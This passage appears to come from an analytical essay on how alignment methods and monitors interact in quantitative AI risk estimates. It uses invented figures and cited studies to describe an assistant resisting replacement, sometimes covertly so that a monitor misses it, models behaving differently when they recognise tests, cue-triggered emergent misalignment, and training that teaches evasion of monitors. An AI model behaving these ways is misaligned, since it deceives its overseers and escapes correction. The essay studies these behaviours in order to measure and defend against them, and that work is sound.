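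Repeating the whole experiment would take a lot of compute, but adding the documents at the end takes much less, because the extra stage uses about 0.2 percent as many tokens as the training before it. A developer could start from one pretrained model and repeat only the extra stage and the post-training, each with and without the method under study. This would measure the variation in results that comes from these later stages, but not how much the results depend on the original pretraining run.

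Full factorial experiments are already practical for methods that work on finished models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods against ten problems, including deception and power seeking. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on one chip. They score each method by the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closes. This share is the preventable fraction if anything short of perfect counts as failure. The agents can build on one another's code, so a winning method may contain several ideas, and its score is then a joint fraction. To measure how two of those ideas interact, a developer could train ten models with neither, ten with each alone and ten with both, which would take 20 hours of training at half an hour per model.

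## When training changes what tests and monitors can detect

Most of the experiments described so far combine methods that change the model itself. Developers usually also add a monitor, which checks the trained model's actions or reasoning and raises an alert when something looks wrong. They can estimate how many failures go unnoticed by multiplying the share of failures that remain after training by the share the monitor misses. This estimate can be wrong if they measured the monitor's detection rate on a model without that training, because the training changes which failures the monitor has to catch.

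### Overt and covert failures

Suppose again that an assistant with no methods applied protects itself in 400 of 1,000 episodes. In 300 of these cases the failure is overt, because the assistant's written reasoning mentions that it wants to avoid replacement. In the other 100 it is covert, and the assistant gives plausible technical reasons against the upgrade. The monitor catches 95 percent of the overt failures and 35 percent of the covert ones, which makes 80 percent overall. The developer then adds a training method that removes 90 percent of the overt failures and 20 percent of the covert ones:

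| Failures per 1,000 episodes | Overt | Covert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| – monitor catches | 285 | 35 | 320 |
| – unnoticed | 15 | 65 | 80 |
| After training | 30 | 80 | 110 |
| – monitor catches | 28.5 | 28 | 56.5 |
| – unnoticed | 1.5 | 52 | 53.5 |

The training leaves 27.5 percent of the baseline failures, and the monitor originally missed 20 percent of failures. Multiplying these rates gives an expected 5.5 percent of the baseline failures, or 22 cases, that go unnoticed. The actual figure is 13.4 percent, or 53.5 cases. The monitor still recognises each type of failure as well as before, but covert failures now make up 73 percent of the total instead of 25 percent, so its overall detection rate has dropped from 80 to about 51 percent.

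Training is likely to remove easy-to-detect failures first, because the people and programs that score a model's answers can only penalise failures they notice. A monitor would often have caught these failures too.

The size of the error has a simple formula. For each baseline failure, let f be the probability that training removes it and d the probability that the monitor catches it if it remains. If training causes no new failures and doesn't change d, the share of baseline failures that go unnoticed is

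(1 − average f)(1 − average d) + covariance of f and d

The first term is the product rule. The covariance is positive when training tends to remove the same failures that the monitor catches. Here it is 7.9 percentage points, which is the whole gap between 5.5 and 13.4 percent. The covariance would be negative if training worked mainly on covert failures. For example, if training removed 20 percent of the overt failures and 90 percent of the covert ones, the monitor's detection rate would rise to 93 percent, and only 4.6 percent of baseline failures would go unnoticed instead of the predicted 12.5 percent.

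An assessor who doesn't know the types can still set an upper limit. Under the same assumptions, unnoticed failures can't exceed the 80 that the monitor missed before training. There would still be 80 if training removed only failures the monitor would have caught.

Counting alerts makes the training look even better. Correct alerts fall by 82 percent, from 320 to 56.5, while failures fall by 72.5 percent and unnoticed failures by only 33 percent. If the assessor divides the 56.5 alerts by the old detection rate of 80 percent, the estimate is 71 failures, 14 of them unnoticed, when there are actually 110 failures, 53.5 of them unnoticed.

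### Screening after vaccination

The same problem arises in cervical screening. Vaccines against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical cancer, mostly target types 16 and 18. These types cause fewer than half of infections but a disproportionate share of precancerous changes. Vaccinated women still need screening for the remaining types. In *Predictable changes in the accuracy of human papillomavirus tests after vaccination*, Rebolj, Brentnall and Cuschieri (2024) point out that the evidence for the two reference tests comes from unvaccinated women. They warn that those detection rates may be wrong for vaccinated women because of "spectrum effects", meaning that a test's accuracy depends on the mix of cases being tested.

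They give the example of a hypothetical population of 100,000 women, 400 of whom would develop cervical cancer within ten years without screening or vaccination. A test that detects 95 percent of the dangerous changes misses 20 of these cancers. If vaccination prevents 70 percent of cancers, 120 remain, and the same test misses six. But if the test detects only 85 percent of the changes in vaccinated women, it misses 18, almost as many as without vaccination.

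Rebolj and colleagues don't claim that detection will fall, let alone this far. Infections in vaccinated women may involve less virus, which would make them harder to detect. But types 16 and 18 can mask other types in the same sample, so the other types may become easier to detect once 16 and 18 are rare. An assessor of an AI system should be similarly careful about assuming which way detection will change. The safest course is to track errors separately in the two groups, as Rebolj and colleagues recommend for screening programmes.

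Alerts can also become less reliable. In *Test Performance of Cervical Cytology Among Adults*, Teoh, Nam and colleagues (2022) studied 46,988 patients whose cervical cells were examined for abnormalities. Among those with an abnormal result, 17.4 percent of patients vaccinated against HPV had precancerous changes or worse, compared with 21.3 percent of unvaccinated patients. False alarms make up a larger share of positive results whenever a disease becomes rarer, so this difference doesn't show whether the test missed more cases.

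A monitor that wrongly raises an alert in 5 percent of good episodes would show the same effect. Before training, 320 of its 350 alerts are correct (91 percent), compared with 56.5 of 101 afterwards (56 percent). The share would have dropped to 66 percent even if the detection rate had stayed at 80 percent. Reviewers who see so many false alarms may pay less attention to each alert and so stop even fewer failures.

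### Misalignment that standard questions miss

Tests before deployment can also miss misbehaviour that remains after training. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave more broadly, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) examined three ways of preventing or reversing misalignment caused by training on bad examples: mixing the bad examples with good ones, training on good examples afterwards, and changing the prompts in the bad examples so that the behaviour seems acceptable. They asked the fine-tuned models eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and sampled 100 answers to each. They then repeated the questions with cues that resembled the training data.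 For models trained on insecure code, the main cue was a system prompt telling the model to fill in a template and format its answer as Python code.

| Method | Model | Misaligned answers, standard questions | With a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing 20% insecure code with 80% good conversations | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| The same | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Training on 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code | GPT-4o | near zero | 0.41% |
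| Rewriting requests to ask for insecure code for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near zero | 7.1% |

Diluting the bad data further had surprisingly little effect on GPT-4o. Under the coding prompt, the rate was 25.0 percent with 90 percent insecure code and only slightly lower with 20 percent. On the standard questions, the models looked well aligned at every mixture up to 90 percent insecure code.

Ordinary cues can trigger misaligned answers. GPT-4o was trained on a set of recipes, a fifth of them for poisonous fish dishes and the rest safe and without fish. It then gave no misaligned answers to a message about being bored on a road trip, but when the message mentioned a fishing trip instead, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned.

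Training on good conversations afterwards worked much better than mixing. Its residual rate of 0.41 percent is about ten times the rate on standard questions, but that is only about ten misaligned answers out of 2,400 (eight questions, 100 answers to each, three training runs). The model still isn't as safe as the original GPT-4o, which gave none, but treating this result as equivalent to 22 percent would be misleading.

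The third approach includes inoculation prompting, in which developers add to the bad training examples an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour. Training then puts less pressure on the model to behave this way without the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues used training data that leads GPT-4.1 to claim to be Hitler in 31 percent of answers. After training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most models almost never made the claim without a system prompt, but they did so nearly every time when that instruction was the system prompt. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought the behaviour back in some models. Results also varied greatly between training runs. Under a prompt to be funny when roleplaying, some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so 90 percent of the time.

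These experiments used small amounts of supervised fine-tuning on deliberately harmful data, and the researchers knew which cues to try. The training companies do may leave less conditional misalignment. In another experiment with inoculation prompting, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the original instruction 21.6 percent of the time after training on another model's answers, but 11.6 percent after training on its own, as it would in reinforcement learning. Including written reasoning in the training examples also reduced conditional misalignment in a different model.

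Some evidence suggests that the problem also occurs in more realistic training. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks. Safety training based on chats reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained on tests where the model acted as an agent.

### Two methods that both score zero

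Conditional misalignment can make the estimated preventable fraction too high for every method at once, because the standard questions leave out the same situations for all of them. Dubiński and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4o trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on standard questions and 65 percent of the time with coding cues. Compared with those rates, mixing in 80 percent good data prevents at least 98 percent of cases on the standard questions but only about 66 percent with coding cues. The comparison is rough because the baseline rates come from a different experiment.

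Suppose two methods, D and E, both reduce the rate on standard questions to exactly zero, and that one in ten real conversations contains a cue. The invented rates in percent are:

| Methods | Standard questions | Questions with a cue | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 | 60 | 24 |
| D | 0 | 30 | 3 |
| E | 0 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Both, if the product rule holds for cued questions | 0 | 3 | 0.3 |
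| Both, if E prevents everything that D prevents | 0 | 6 | 0.6 |

D and E both have a measured failure rate of zero on the standard questions, although D leaves five times as many failures as E in real use. Even by asking more standard questions, the developer can't tell whether adding D to E would halve the remaining failures or achieve nothing, because the measured rate is zero either way. The product rule predicts zero for the pair, and the ratio contrast is undefined because it divides zero by zero.

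Developers could include the cues in their tests, but those who don't know about the bad training data are unlikely to guess them, as Dubiński and colleagues note. The researchers suggest making standard tests as broad as possible or using tools that search for unintended behaviour based on the structure of the training data. Broader tests may not reliably catch unknown cues, however. Developers may also have to learn from real use. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that its existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests.

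### When a model recognises a test

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two reasons why a model might behave differently when it detects signs of a test. The model may have learned habits that happen to work only in test-like situations, or it may behave differently in tests because that serves its goals. The paper argues that the model's behaviour in the tests cannot show which reason applies. For forecasting the failure rate, the reason matters less than how much the model's behaviour differs between tests and real use.

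A method can appear to work simply because the trained model recognises tests more often. Suppose the assistant protects itself in 10 percent of episodes that it recognises as tests and in 50 percent of the others. If it recognises a quarter of the test episodes, the measured rate is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 50, or 40 percent. If training raises the share it recognises to three-quarters and changes nothing else, the measured rate drops to 20 percent. This halves the measured rate, as method A does in the running example, but the rate in real use, where the assistant doesn't think anyone is testing it, would still be 50 percent.

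Often, only part of a reduction will come from recognising tests. Suppose that after training the assistant recognises half of the tests, and fails 6 percent of the tests it recognises and 34 percent of those it doesn't. The measured rate is again 20 percent. We can separate the two effects by applying the new failure rates to the old share of recognised tests, which gives 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 34, or 27 percent. So 13 of the 20 points come from changed behaviour and 7 from recognising more tests. In real use, the rate would fall from 50 to 34 percent, a preventable fraction of 32 percent instead of the 50 percent measured in tests.

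This calculation requires knowing when a model recognises a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, measures how often a model mentions being tested without being asked, and whether it can tell tests from real use when asked. Neither measurement is quite what the calculation needs, because a model could act on a suspicion without mentioning it, or be able to recognise a test without considering whether it is in one. The episodes in which a model mentions a test may also be the most artificial ones, where its behaviour could differ for other reasons.

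A more direct approach is to change how strongly the model represents being in a test and then run the same episodes again. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Hua and colleagues in which altering a model's internal activity made its answers more like those it gives in real use. If researchers did this before and after training, they could estimate the method's effect without relying on what the model mentions. They would still have to check that the intervention changed only the model's belief about being tested. The same paper describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable.

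### Measuring the monitor again

Some monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, OpenAI says this is far more effective for detecting misbehaviour than looking only at actions and answers, but notes a widespread worry that it may be fragile to changes in training methods, data and scale. Training a model on a monitor's verdicts can weaken the monitor, because the model may learn to evade detection while continuing to misbehave.

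OpenAI says it keeps the chain of thought hidden from the programs that score answers in training. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's early guidelines for reinforcement learning, published in September 2026 as *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, recommend the same practice. They also recommend that developers track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds for blocking.

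*Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that OpenAI accidentally broke the rule against grading the chain of thought in some of its training. The company found no clear loss of monitorability, but it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It expects that enough pressure of this kind would eventually make the chain of thought less informative.

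The example with overt and covert failures shows that a monitor's detection rate can drop even if graders never see the reasoning and the monitor recognises each type of failure as well as before. Developers therefore need to measure that rate again after training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes evaluating monitorability during training and before deployment. OpenAI has also released many of its monitorability tests and reported results for individual models, from o3 to GPT-5.4. A risk assessor needs a more specific number, the share of relevant failures that the monitor catches in the model about to be deployed.

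To get this number, developers have to find failures without using the monitor. If they count only the failures that trigger an alert, the detection rate will always be 100 percent. The reversal test described earlier avoids this problem by comparing a model's advice in two roles. Developers could use it to collect cases of self-preservation and then check how many the monitor catches.

The better the training works, the more testing this takes. In the invented example, measuring the original detection rate of 80 percent to within 5 percentage points would take about 250 failures, which the developer could collect from roughly 600 episodes. Measuring the new rate of 51 percent with the same precision would take about 380 failures, and because failures are now much rarer, collecting them would take about 3,500 episodes. These numbers assume a single trained model. If another training run produced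 a different mix of overt and covert failures, the developer would have to measure the detection rate again for that model.

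## Putting interactions into a quantitative risk model

In the earlier example of a company that asks its assistant about 1,000 upgrades a year, each percentage point of self-preservation costs $5,000. To forecast the loss, the assessor needs the self-preservation rate with every method in place. If the developer has measured that rate, the assessor can use it. If not, the assessor has to estimate it, choosing a model based on which combinations of methods the developer has tested.

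### Bounds

Even the separate rates alone give a best and a worst case. If adding a method never makes things worse, several methods together leave at most what the best of them leaves on its own. For a baseline rate r,

0 ≤ joint rate ≤ r × (1 − largest preventable fraction)

For A and B, this is the range of zero to 16 percent given earlier, so the loss is between zero and $80,000 a year. If the assessor can also rule out cases that only the two methods together prevent, the joint fraction can't exceed the sum of the separate fractions, which can raise the lower limit. It doesn't for A and B, whose fractions sum to 110 percent, but two methods with fractions of 20 and 30 percent would leave between 50 and 70 percent of cases.

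Bounds are enough for some decisions. If the company can accept a loss of up to $100,000 a year, A and B together are good enough even in the worst case. But the worst-case estimate counts only the best method. With ten methods that each prevent half of the cases, the assessor would still have to allow for half of the cases remaining.

The upper limit also fails if adding a method does harm, as post-training seems to have done to the model that Tice and colleagues trained on documents about well-behaved AI. Measurement error can also make the upper limit too low. If the 16 percent for B came from one training run with 1,000 episodes, and rates varied between runs by the 3 points assumed earlier, the true average could be as high as 22 percent. The worst-case loss would then be about $110,000, over the company's limit.

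### The product rule with an interaction factor

To get a narrower range, an assessor can start from the product rule and multiply the result by a factor k:

joint rate = r × (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)… × k

For two methods, k is the ratio contrast, so a value above 1 means redundancy. The assessor needs the separate fractions, along with three estimates of k: a lowest value, a highest value and a best guess. The risk model of Murray and colleagues already takes these three estimates for its other inputs, so k can go into the same simulation.

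The bounds limit k to at most 2 for A and B, because the product rule predicts 8 percent and the rate can't exceed 16 percent unless one method does harm. For any pair, the maximum k is 1 divided by the share of cases that the weaker method leaves. The results from Tice and colleagues give some idea of plausible values. The contrast was about 0.7 for filtering and added documents before post-training, and between 1.3 and 2.2 for added documents and post-training, though each figure rests on single training runs.

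An assessor might therefore choose a range of 0.7 to 2 for A and B, with a best guess of 1.3. This gives a rate between 5.6 and 16 percent, with a best guess of 10.4 percent. The measured rate of 12 percent is within that range. The corresponding loss is between $28,000 and $80,000, with a best guess of $52,000.

The result can still be badly wrong if the fractions refer to a different unit from the baseline rate. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026), which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit known weaknesses in software, multiplies that likelihood by one minus the effectiveness of each security control. It counts a control only against the kinds of attack it covers, so a network control gets no credit against attacks that require physical access. But the likelihood may summarise many attempts. If L is the likelihood without the control and e is its effectiveness against each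 attempt, the likelihood that remains is

1 − (1 − L)^(1 − e)

The formula for separate attempts always gives a higher result than L × (1 − e). For example, if L is 99 percent and e is 90 percent, it gives 37 percent, while the simple product is 9.9 percent. An assessor therefore needs to know whether a method's measured fraction refers to attempts or to whole tasks.

### A log-linear model

A factor chosen for one pair doesn't show what happens when a third method is added. If the developer has run a factorial experiment that covers the pairs, the assessor can fit a log-linear model:

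log(rate) = a + Σ bᵢxᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

Here xᵢ is 1 if method i is in place and 0 if it isn't. The coefficient a is the logarithm of the baseline rate, each b is the effect of one method alone, and each c is the logarithm of the ratio contrast for a pair. With natural logarithms, b is −0.69 for A and −0.92 for B, and c is 0.41. For five methods, the model has 16 coefficients and predicts the rates for all 32 combinations.

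Estimates of the pairwise terms are usually noisy, so it makes sense to pull them towards a value that seemed plausible before the experiment, called the prior. If e is the standard error of the measured term and s is the standard deviation of the prior, the combined estimate is

(s² × measured value + e² × prior value) / (s² + e²)

Suppose the assessor expects the product rule to hold roughly, and is 95 percent confident that the ratio contrast lies between 0.5 and 2. The prior value of c is 0 and s is 0.35. The developer measures a contrast of 1.5 with one training run of 1,000 episodes in each condition. The standard error is 0.38, and the estimate shrinks to 1.2. If the same contrast came from ten runs of 100 episodes per condition, the standard error would be 0.18 and the estimate would be 1.4. Fitting all four rates together puts the pair's rate at 10.8 percent in the first case and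 11.6 percent in the second, compared with the measured 12 percent.

With one run per condition, the prior has slightly more weight than the data, so the assessor should publish the prior to let readers repeat the calculation with a different one.

The model assumes no interactions among three or more methods, and it can fail badly when methods overlap. For example, if each of five methods leaves 50 percent of cases when used alone and each pair leaves 41 percent, the ratio contrast for each pair is 0.41/0.25, or 1.64. The model then predicts that three of these methods together leave 0.5³ × 1.64³, or 55 percent, of cases, so adding the third appears to do harm. For all five, it predicts more than four times as many cases as the baseline. To use the model for larger sets, an assessor therefore needs at least a few tests with many methods in place.

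### Hidden types of case or world

Methods can leave 41 percent in pairs without doing any harm if they all work well in the same circumstances and badly in the same circumstances. A model with hidden types represents this directly. If a share wₜ of the baseline risk belongs to type t, and method i removes a fraction fᵢₜ of it, the share of risk that remains is

Σ wₜ × (1 − f₁ₜ)(1 − f₂ₜ)…

The product rule applies within each type but not to the total. The earlier example, which included 100 cases that neither A nor B could remove, is a model of this kind with two types of case.

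The types can also be possible states of the world. Suppose that in half of the possible worlds, training changes what the model is disposed to do, and each method removes 90 percent of the risk. In the other half, training mostly changes how the model behaves in tests, and each method removes only 10 percent of the risk in real use. The baseline risk is the same in both. An assessor who can't tell which world is the real one would estimate that each method removes 50 percent. Two methods leave 1 percent of the risk in the first half and 81 percent in the second, for an average of 41 percent:

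| Number of methods | Risk left according to the product rule | Risk left with the two kinds of world |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 36.5% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 29.5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17.4% |

Ten methods reduce the risk by the same amount as 2.5 independent ones would, because 0.5 to the power of 2.5 is about 0.17. It would take about 60 methods to lower the risk to the 0.1 percent that the product rule predicts for ten.

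If the halves are types of case, the two methods together leave 41 percent of cases, but if they are possible worlds, the methods leave either 1 or 81 percent. For the company with a baseline loss of $200,000, the expected loss with two methods is $82,000, but in the possible-worlds reading the actual loss would be about $2,000 or $162,000. A company that can't afford to lose more than $100,000 would care about the even chance of losing $162,000. It could also learn a lot from one good measurement of a single method in real use, since the result would be close to 10 or 90 percent and never 50.

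This model also changes which method to add next. Almost all of the risk remaining after two methods is in the half where they work badly. A third method of the same kind would lower total risk only from 41 to 36.5 percent. A method that halves the risk in the bad half and does nothing in the good half would lower it to 21 percent, even though on its own it would prevent only 25 percent of the risk.

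*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a theoretical paper from the company Bud Ecosystem, uses the same formula for AI systems that make repeated attempts at security tasks. If Θ is the chance that one attempt solves a particular task, the share of tasks still unsolved after n attempts is the average of (1 − Θ)ⁿ across tasks. The paper proves that the average success rate and the correlation between attempts don't determine how many tasks will eventually be solved.

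The same problem arises with alignment methods. If each method removes 90 percent of the risk in half of the worlds and 10 percent in the rest, one method leaves 50 percent of the risk, two leave 41 percent, and ten leave 17 percent. If each method instead removes 82 percent in 61 percent of the worlds and nothing in the others, the results for one and two methods are the same, but ten leave 39 percent. Other mixtures that match these results for one and two methods leave as little as 8 percent with ten methods. The developer has to test larger combinations to narrow this range.

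Statisticians often treat n correlated observations as n/[1 + (n − 1)c] independent ones, where c is the correlation. This shortcut also gives the wrong answer in the example with two equal halves. There c is 0.64, so ten methods count as about 1.5 independent ones, which would leave 36 percent of the risk instead of the correct 17 percent. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* points out that the formula describes how precisely one can estimate an average, and that using it to predict how often every attempt fails requires a separate assumption.

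### A Bayesian network

When a method changes several steps on the way to harm, the assessor can use a Bayesian network, a diagram of events in which each event has a table of probabilities that depend on the events leading directly to it. The table for the rate of misbehaviour has one row for each combination of methods.

Here is such a table for A and B, with an invented split of self-preservation into overt and covert failures. As before, the monitor misses 5 percent of overt failures and 65 percent of covert ones:

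| Methods | Overt failures | Covert failures | All failures | Unnoticed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 10% | 40% | 8.0% |
| A | 12% | 8% | 20% | 5.8% |
| B | 7% | 9% | 16% | 6.2% |
| A and B | 4% | 8% | 12% | 5.4% |

The last column is the overt rate times 0.05 plus the covert rate times 0.65. B leaves fewer failures than A but more unnoticed ones. Multiplying the 12 percent failure rate for A and B combined by the monitor's original miss rate of 20 percent would put unnoticed failures at only 2.4 percent. The network avoids this error because it tracks overt and covert failures separately. It also gives a better estimate of a method's value. If the company stops every failure the monitor catches and the rest of the chain stays the same, adding A to B saves $4,000 a year, compared with $20,000 if there were no monitor.

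A network can also represent a cause that affects every method. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that both methods improve test results but have no effect in real use. The expected rate with both is then 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 40, or 17.6 percent. Adding more methods that depend on the same assumption can't bring the expected rate below 8 percent (0.2 × 40).

The main difficulty is filling in the table. It doubles in size with each added method, so ten methods need 1,024 rows, and the developer will have tested only a few of those combinations. The assessor has to fill in the rest using one of the simpler models. If that model is the product rule, the network will look detailed but will contain the same error.

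### How published models treat mitigations

Murray and colleagues' methodology for AI risk uses a Bayesian network. When an attack needs several steps to succeed, the network multiplies the probabilities of the steps. When either of two routes is enough, it calculates the chance that at least one succeeds, assuming they are independent. If several steps depend on the same thing, such as the attacker's skill, the assessor can add it to the network as a shared cause. Murray and colleagues also mention copulas, which make quantities vary together without specifying why, but chose not to use them.

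Assuming independence overstates the risk when attack routes are positively correlated, but understates it when safeguards are. If an attacker has two routes that each succeed half the time, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75 percent if they are independent, but only 50 percent if they always succeed or fail together. If two safeguards each fail half the time, the chance that both fail is 25 percent if they are independent, but 50 percent if they always fail together. An assumption that is cautious in a model of attacks can therefore make combined alignment methods look safer than they are.

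Murray and colleagues are particularly worried that the tests behind their risk estimates could understate an AI model's abilities, either because the testers didn't try hard enough or because the model deliberately did badly. They expect this uncertainty to outweigh all the others once someone includes it in the risk model, because it would affect every estimate at once.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to cyberattacks. It models nine kinds of attack, from simple phishing to espionage by states. Experts estimate the probability of each step given that the previous step succeeded, so their estimates can account for some dependence between steps. An assessor could ask the same kind of question about alignment methods, such as what share of the cases that remain after A would be removed by B.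 In the running example, the correct answer is 40 percent, which leaves 60 percent of those cases. The starting rate of 40 percent therefore falls to 40 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 12 percent.

The cyber models don't include new defences that potential victims might adopt in response to AI, and they assume that attackers can get around the safeguards on AI models. Murray and colleagues suggest that a later version could multiply the risk by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. This would be enough if someone had measured that probability with all the safeguards in place, but calculating it from separate tests of each safeguard would raise the same questions about overlap.

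*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* warns against assuming that a control that removes half of the weighted risk also halves the rate of harmful events. Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts a year, divided equally between two routes, and one attempt in ten succeeds on either route. Closing one route removes half of the weighted risk. But if the attacker moves all 100 attempts to the other route, ten will still succeed each year. The paper instead recommends listing scenarios that can't overlap, estimating how likely harm is in each with all the controls in place, and adding any harm that the controls themselves cause. It doesn't test this approach on data.

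*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a related, qualitative argument that restricting access to a system can make monitoring easier, so one safeguard can partly make up for weaknesses in another. But it also argues that a critical barrier's failure can open a route to harm that improvements elsewhere won't close.

No published model of misalignment risk appears to estimate interaction terms between alignment methods. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) lists two open questions that are more basic: how large the risk of losing control of current AI systems is, and which combinations of capabilities and propensities make the risk greater than the sum of its parts. For now, an assessor who includes an interaction in a model of misalignment risk has to rely on new experiments or judgement.

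### Shared failure modes as a source of priors

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, offer a starting point for that judgement. They examine defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that safety doesn't depend on any one of them. According to the online magazine Foom, safety documents from Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all mention plans to use this strategy. Dung and Mai show how much it depends on the safeguards failing independently. If ten techniques each fail with a probability of 10 percent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one in ten if they always fail together.

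They compare seven alignment techniques and seven failure modes, which are conditions under which a technique might not provide safety:

- Cost: developers are unwilling or unable to accept the expense or the loss of performance.
- Capability: AI systems become extremely capable or improve in sudden jumps.
- Deception: models start pretending to be aligned early in training.
- Collusion: AI systems cooperate to undermine oversight.
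- Emergent misalignment: training on a narrow bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more broadly.
- Evaluation: judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Generalisation: the model applies its alignment training to new situations in dangerous ways.

Their results are as follows:

| Technique | Prone to | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback: rewarding answers that people prefer | Capability, deception, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalisation | – |
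| AI feedback: the same, but an AI judges the answers using written principles | The same five and collusion | – |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | The same six as AI feedback | – |
| Debate: AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge | Capability, collusion, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalisation | Cost |
| Representation engineering: changing internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty | Deception, generalisation | – |
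| Scientist AI: building a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own | Cost | Capability, collusion |
| Iterated amplification: a person splits tasks among weaker AIs, and a stronger AI learns from the result | Cost, generalisation | – |

The three techniques at the top are the easiest to add to current training, and they share five failure modes. Debate and representation engineering share only one, generalisation, so Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them. They also argue that a technique can be worth developing even if it fails more often than others, as long as it fails under different conditions. This matches the hidden-types example, where the best addition was a method that prevented only 25 percent of the risk on its own.

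An assessor could use the comparison to choose a prior for the interaction factor, k. It should probably be well above 1 for AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation, but could be close to 1 for debate and representation engineering. The number of shared failure modes doesn't determine k, because some are much more likely than others. Cost is a different kind of problem, since it affects whether developers use a technique, not how well it works.

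Dung and Mai acknowledge that their ratings are uncertain, and their text doesn't always agree with their table. For example, they rate iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion in the table, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. In the text, they also sum up representation engineering as prone only to deception, although elsewhere they call generalisation a key problem for it.

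A better use of the comparison is to treat each failure mode as a possible world in the hidden-types model. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that models become deceptive early in training. AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation each leave 90 percent of the risk in that world and 10 percent otherwise, for an average of 26 percent. The product rule gives 6.8 percent for the two together, but multiplying within each world and then averaging gives 17 percent. If debate also leaves 26 percent but works equally well in both worlds, combining it with AI feedback leaves 6.8 percent. These percentages are invented, and an assessor would have to get real ones from experts or experiments. But the comparison at least suggests which worlds to include and which techniques would fail together in each.

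A LessWrong reader objected to the paper and to Foom's article about it. The reader argued that correlations between failure modes don't matter when the threat is an intelligent adversary, who can make safeguards fail together even if their failures would normally be unrelated, but said the analysis might be useful for current systems. The article's author replied that the criticism was valid.

The objection is a good reason not to rely on averages from ordinary tests. If the two halves in the hidden-types example are types of situation, an adversary would look for the type in which the methods work badly. Two methods would then leave 81 percent of the risk instead of 41, and ten would leave 35 percent instead of 17. The combined attack that defeats both safeguards in *Deep Ignorance* is a similar case.

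But the objection goes too far when it says correlations don't matter at all. An adversary can only exploit situations in which every safeguard fails, so it is still worth finding out whether such situations exist and how hard they are to bring about. If a system might look for gaps in its own safeguards, an assessor can report two figures, one for the mix of situations in the tests and one for the worst type of situation.

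### A reporting template

A published result is useful in a risk model only if readers can tell what the percentages refer to and how the authors arrived at the combined figure. For A and B, a short report could look like this:

| Item | What to state | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | What the rate is a share of: episodes, training runs or possible worlds | Episodes, averaged over training runs |
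| Scale | How the report measures interaction | Ratio contrast of 1.5; additive contrast of 16 points |
| Baseline | The rate without the methods, and which other training and monitoring was in place | 40%, with all other training unchanged and no monitor |
| Cells tested | Which combinations the developer measured, with the number of runs and episodes | All four, with ten runs of 100 episodes each |
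| Joint estimate | The rate with all methods, and whether it is measured or predicted | 12%, measured |
| Range | The uncertainty, and the model and prior behind it | 9% to 15%, from the variation between runs and episodes, with no prior |
| Value of the next method | What the next method would add to those already in place | Not yet tested |

The last item often matters most for a decision, and it is the hardest to get from separate tests. Suppose the developer is considering method C, which removes 50 percent of baseline cases on its own. If C never does harm, adding it to A and B will lower the rate by between 0 and 12 points. The product rule predicts a drop of 6 points, worth $30,000 a year. But if C can't remove the 100 hard cases that A and B also leave, the drop will be only 1.3 points, worth about $7,000. If C costs $20,000 a year, it is worth adding in the first case but not in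 the second. The developer should therefore test all three methods together before paying for C.
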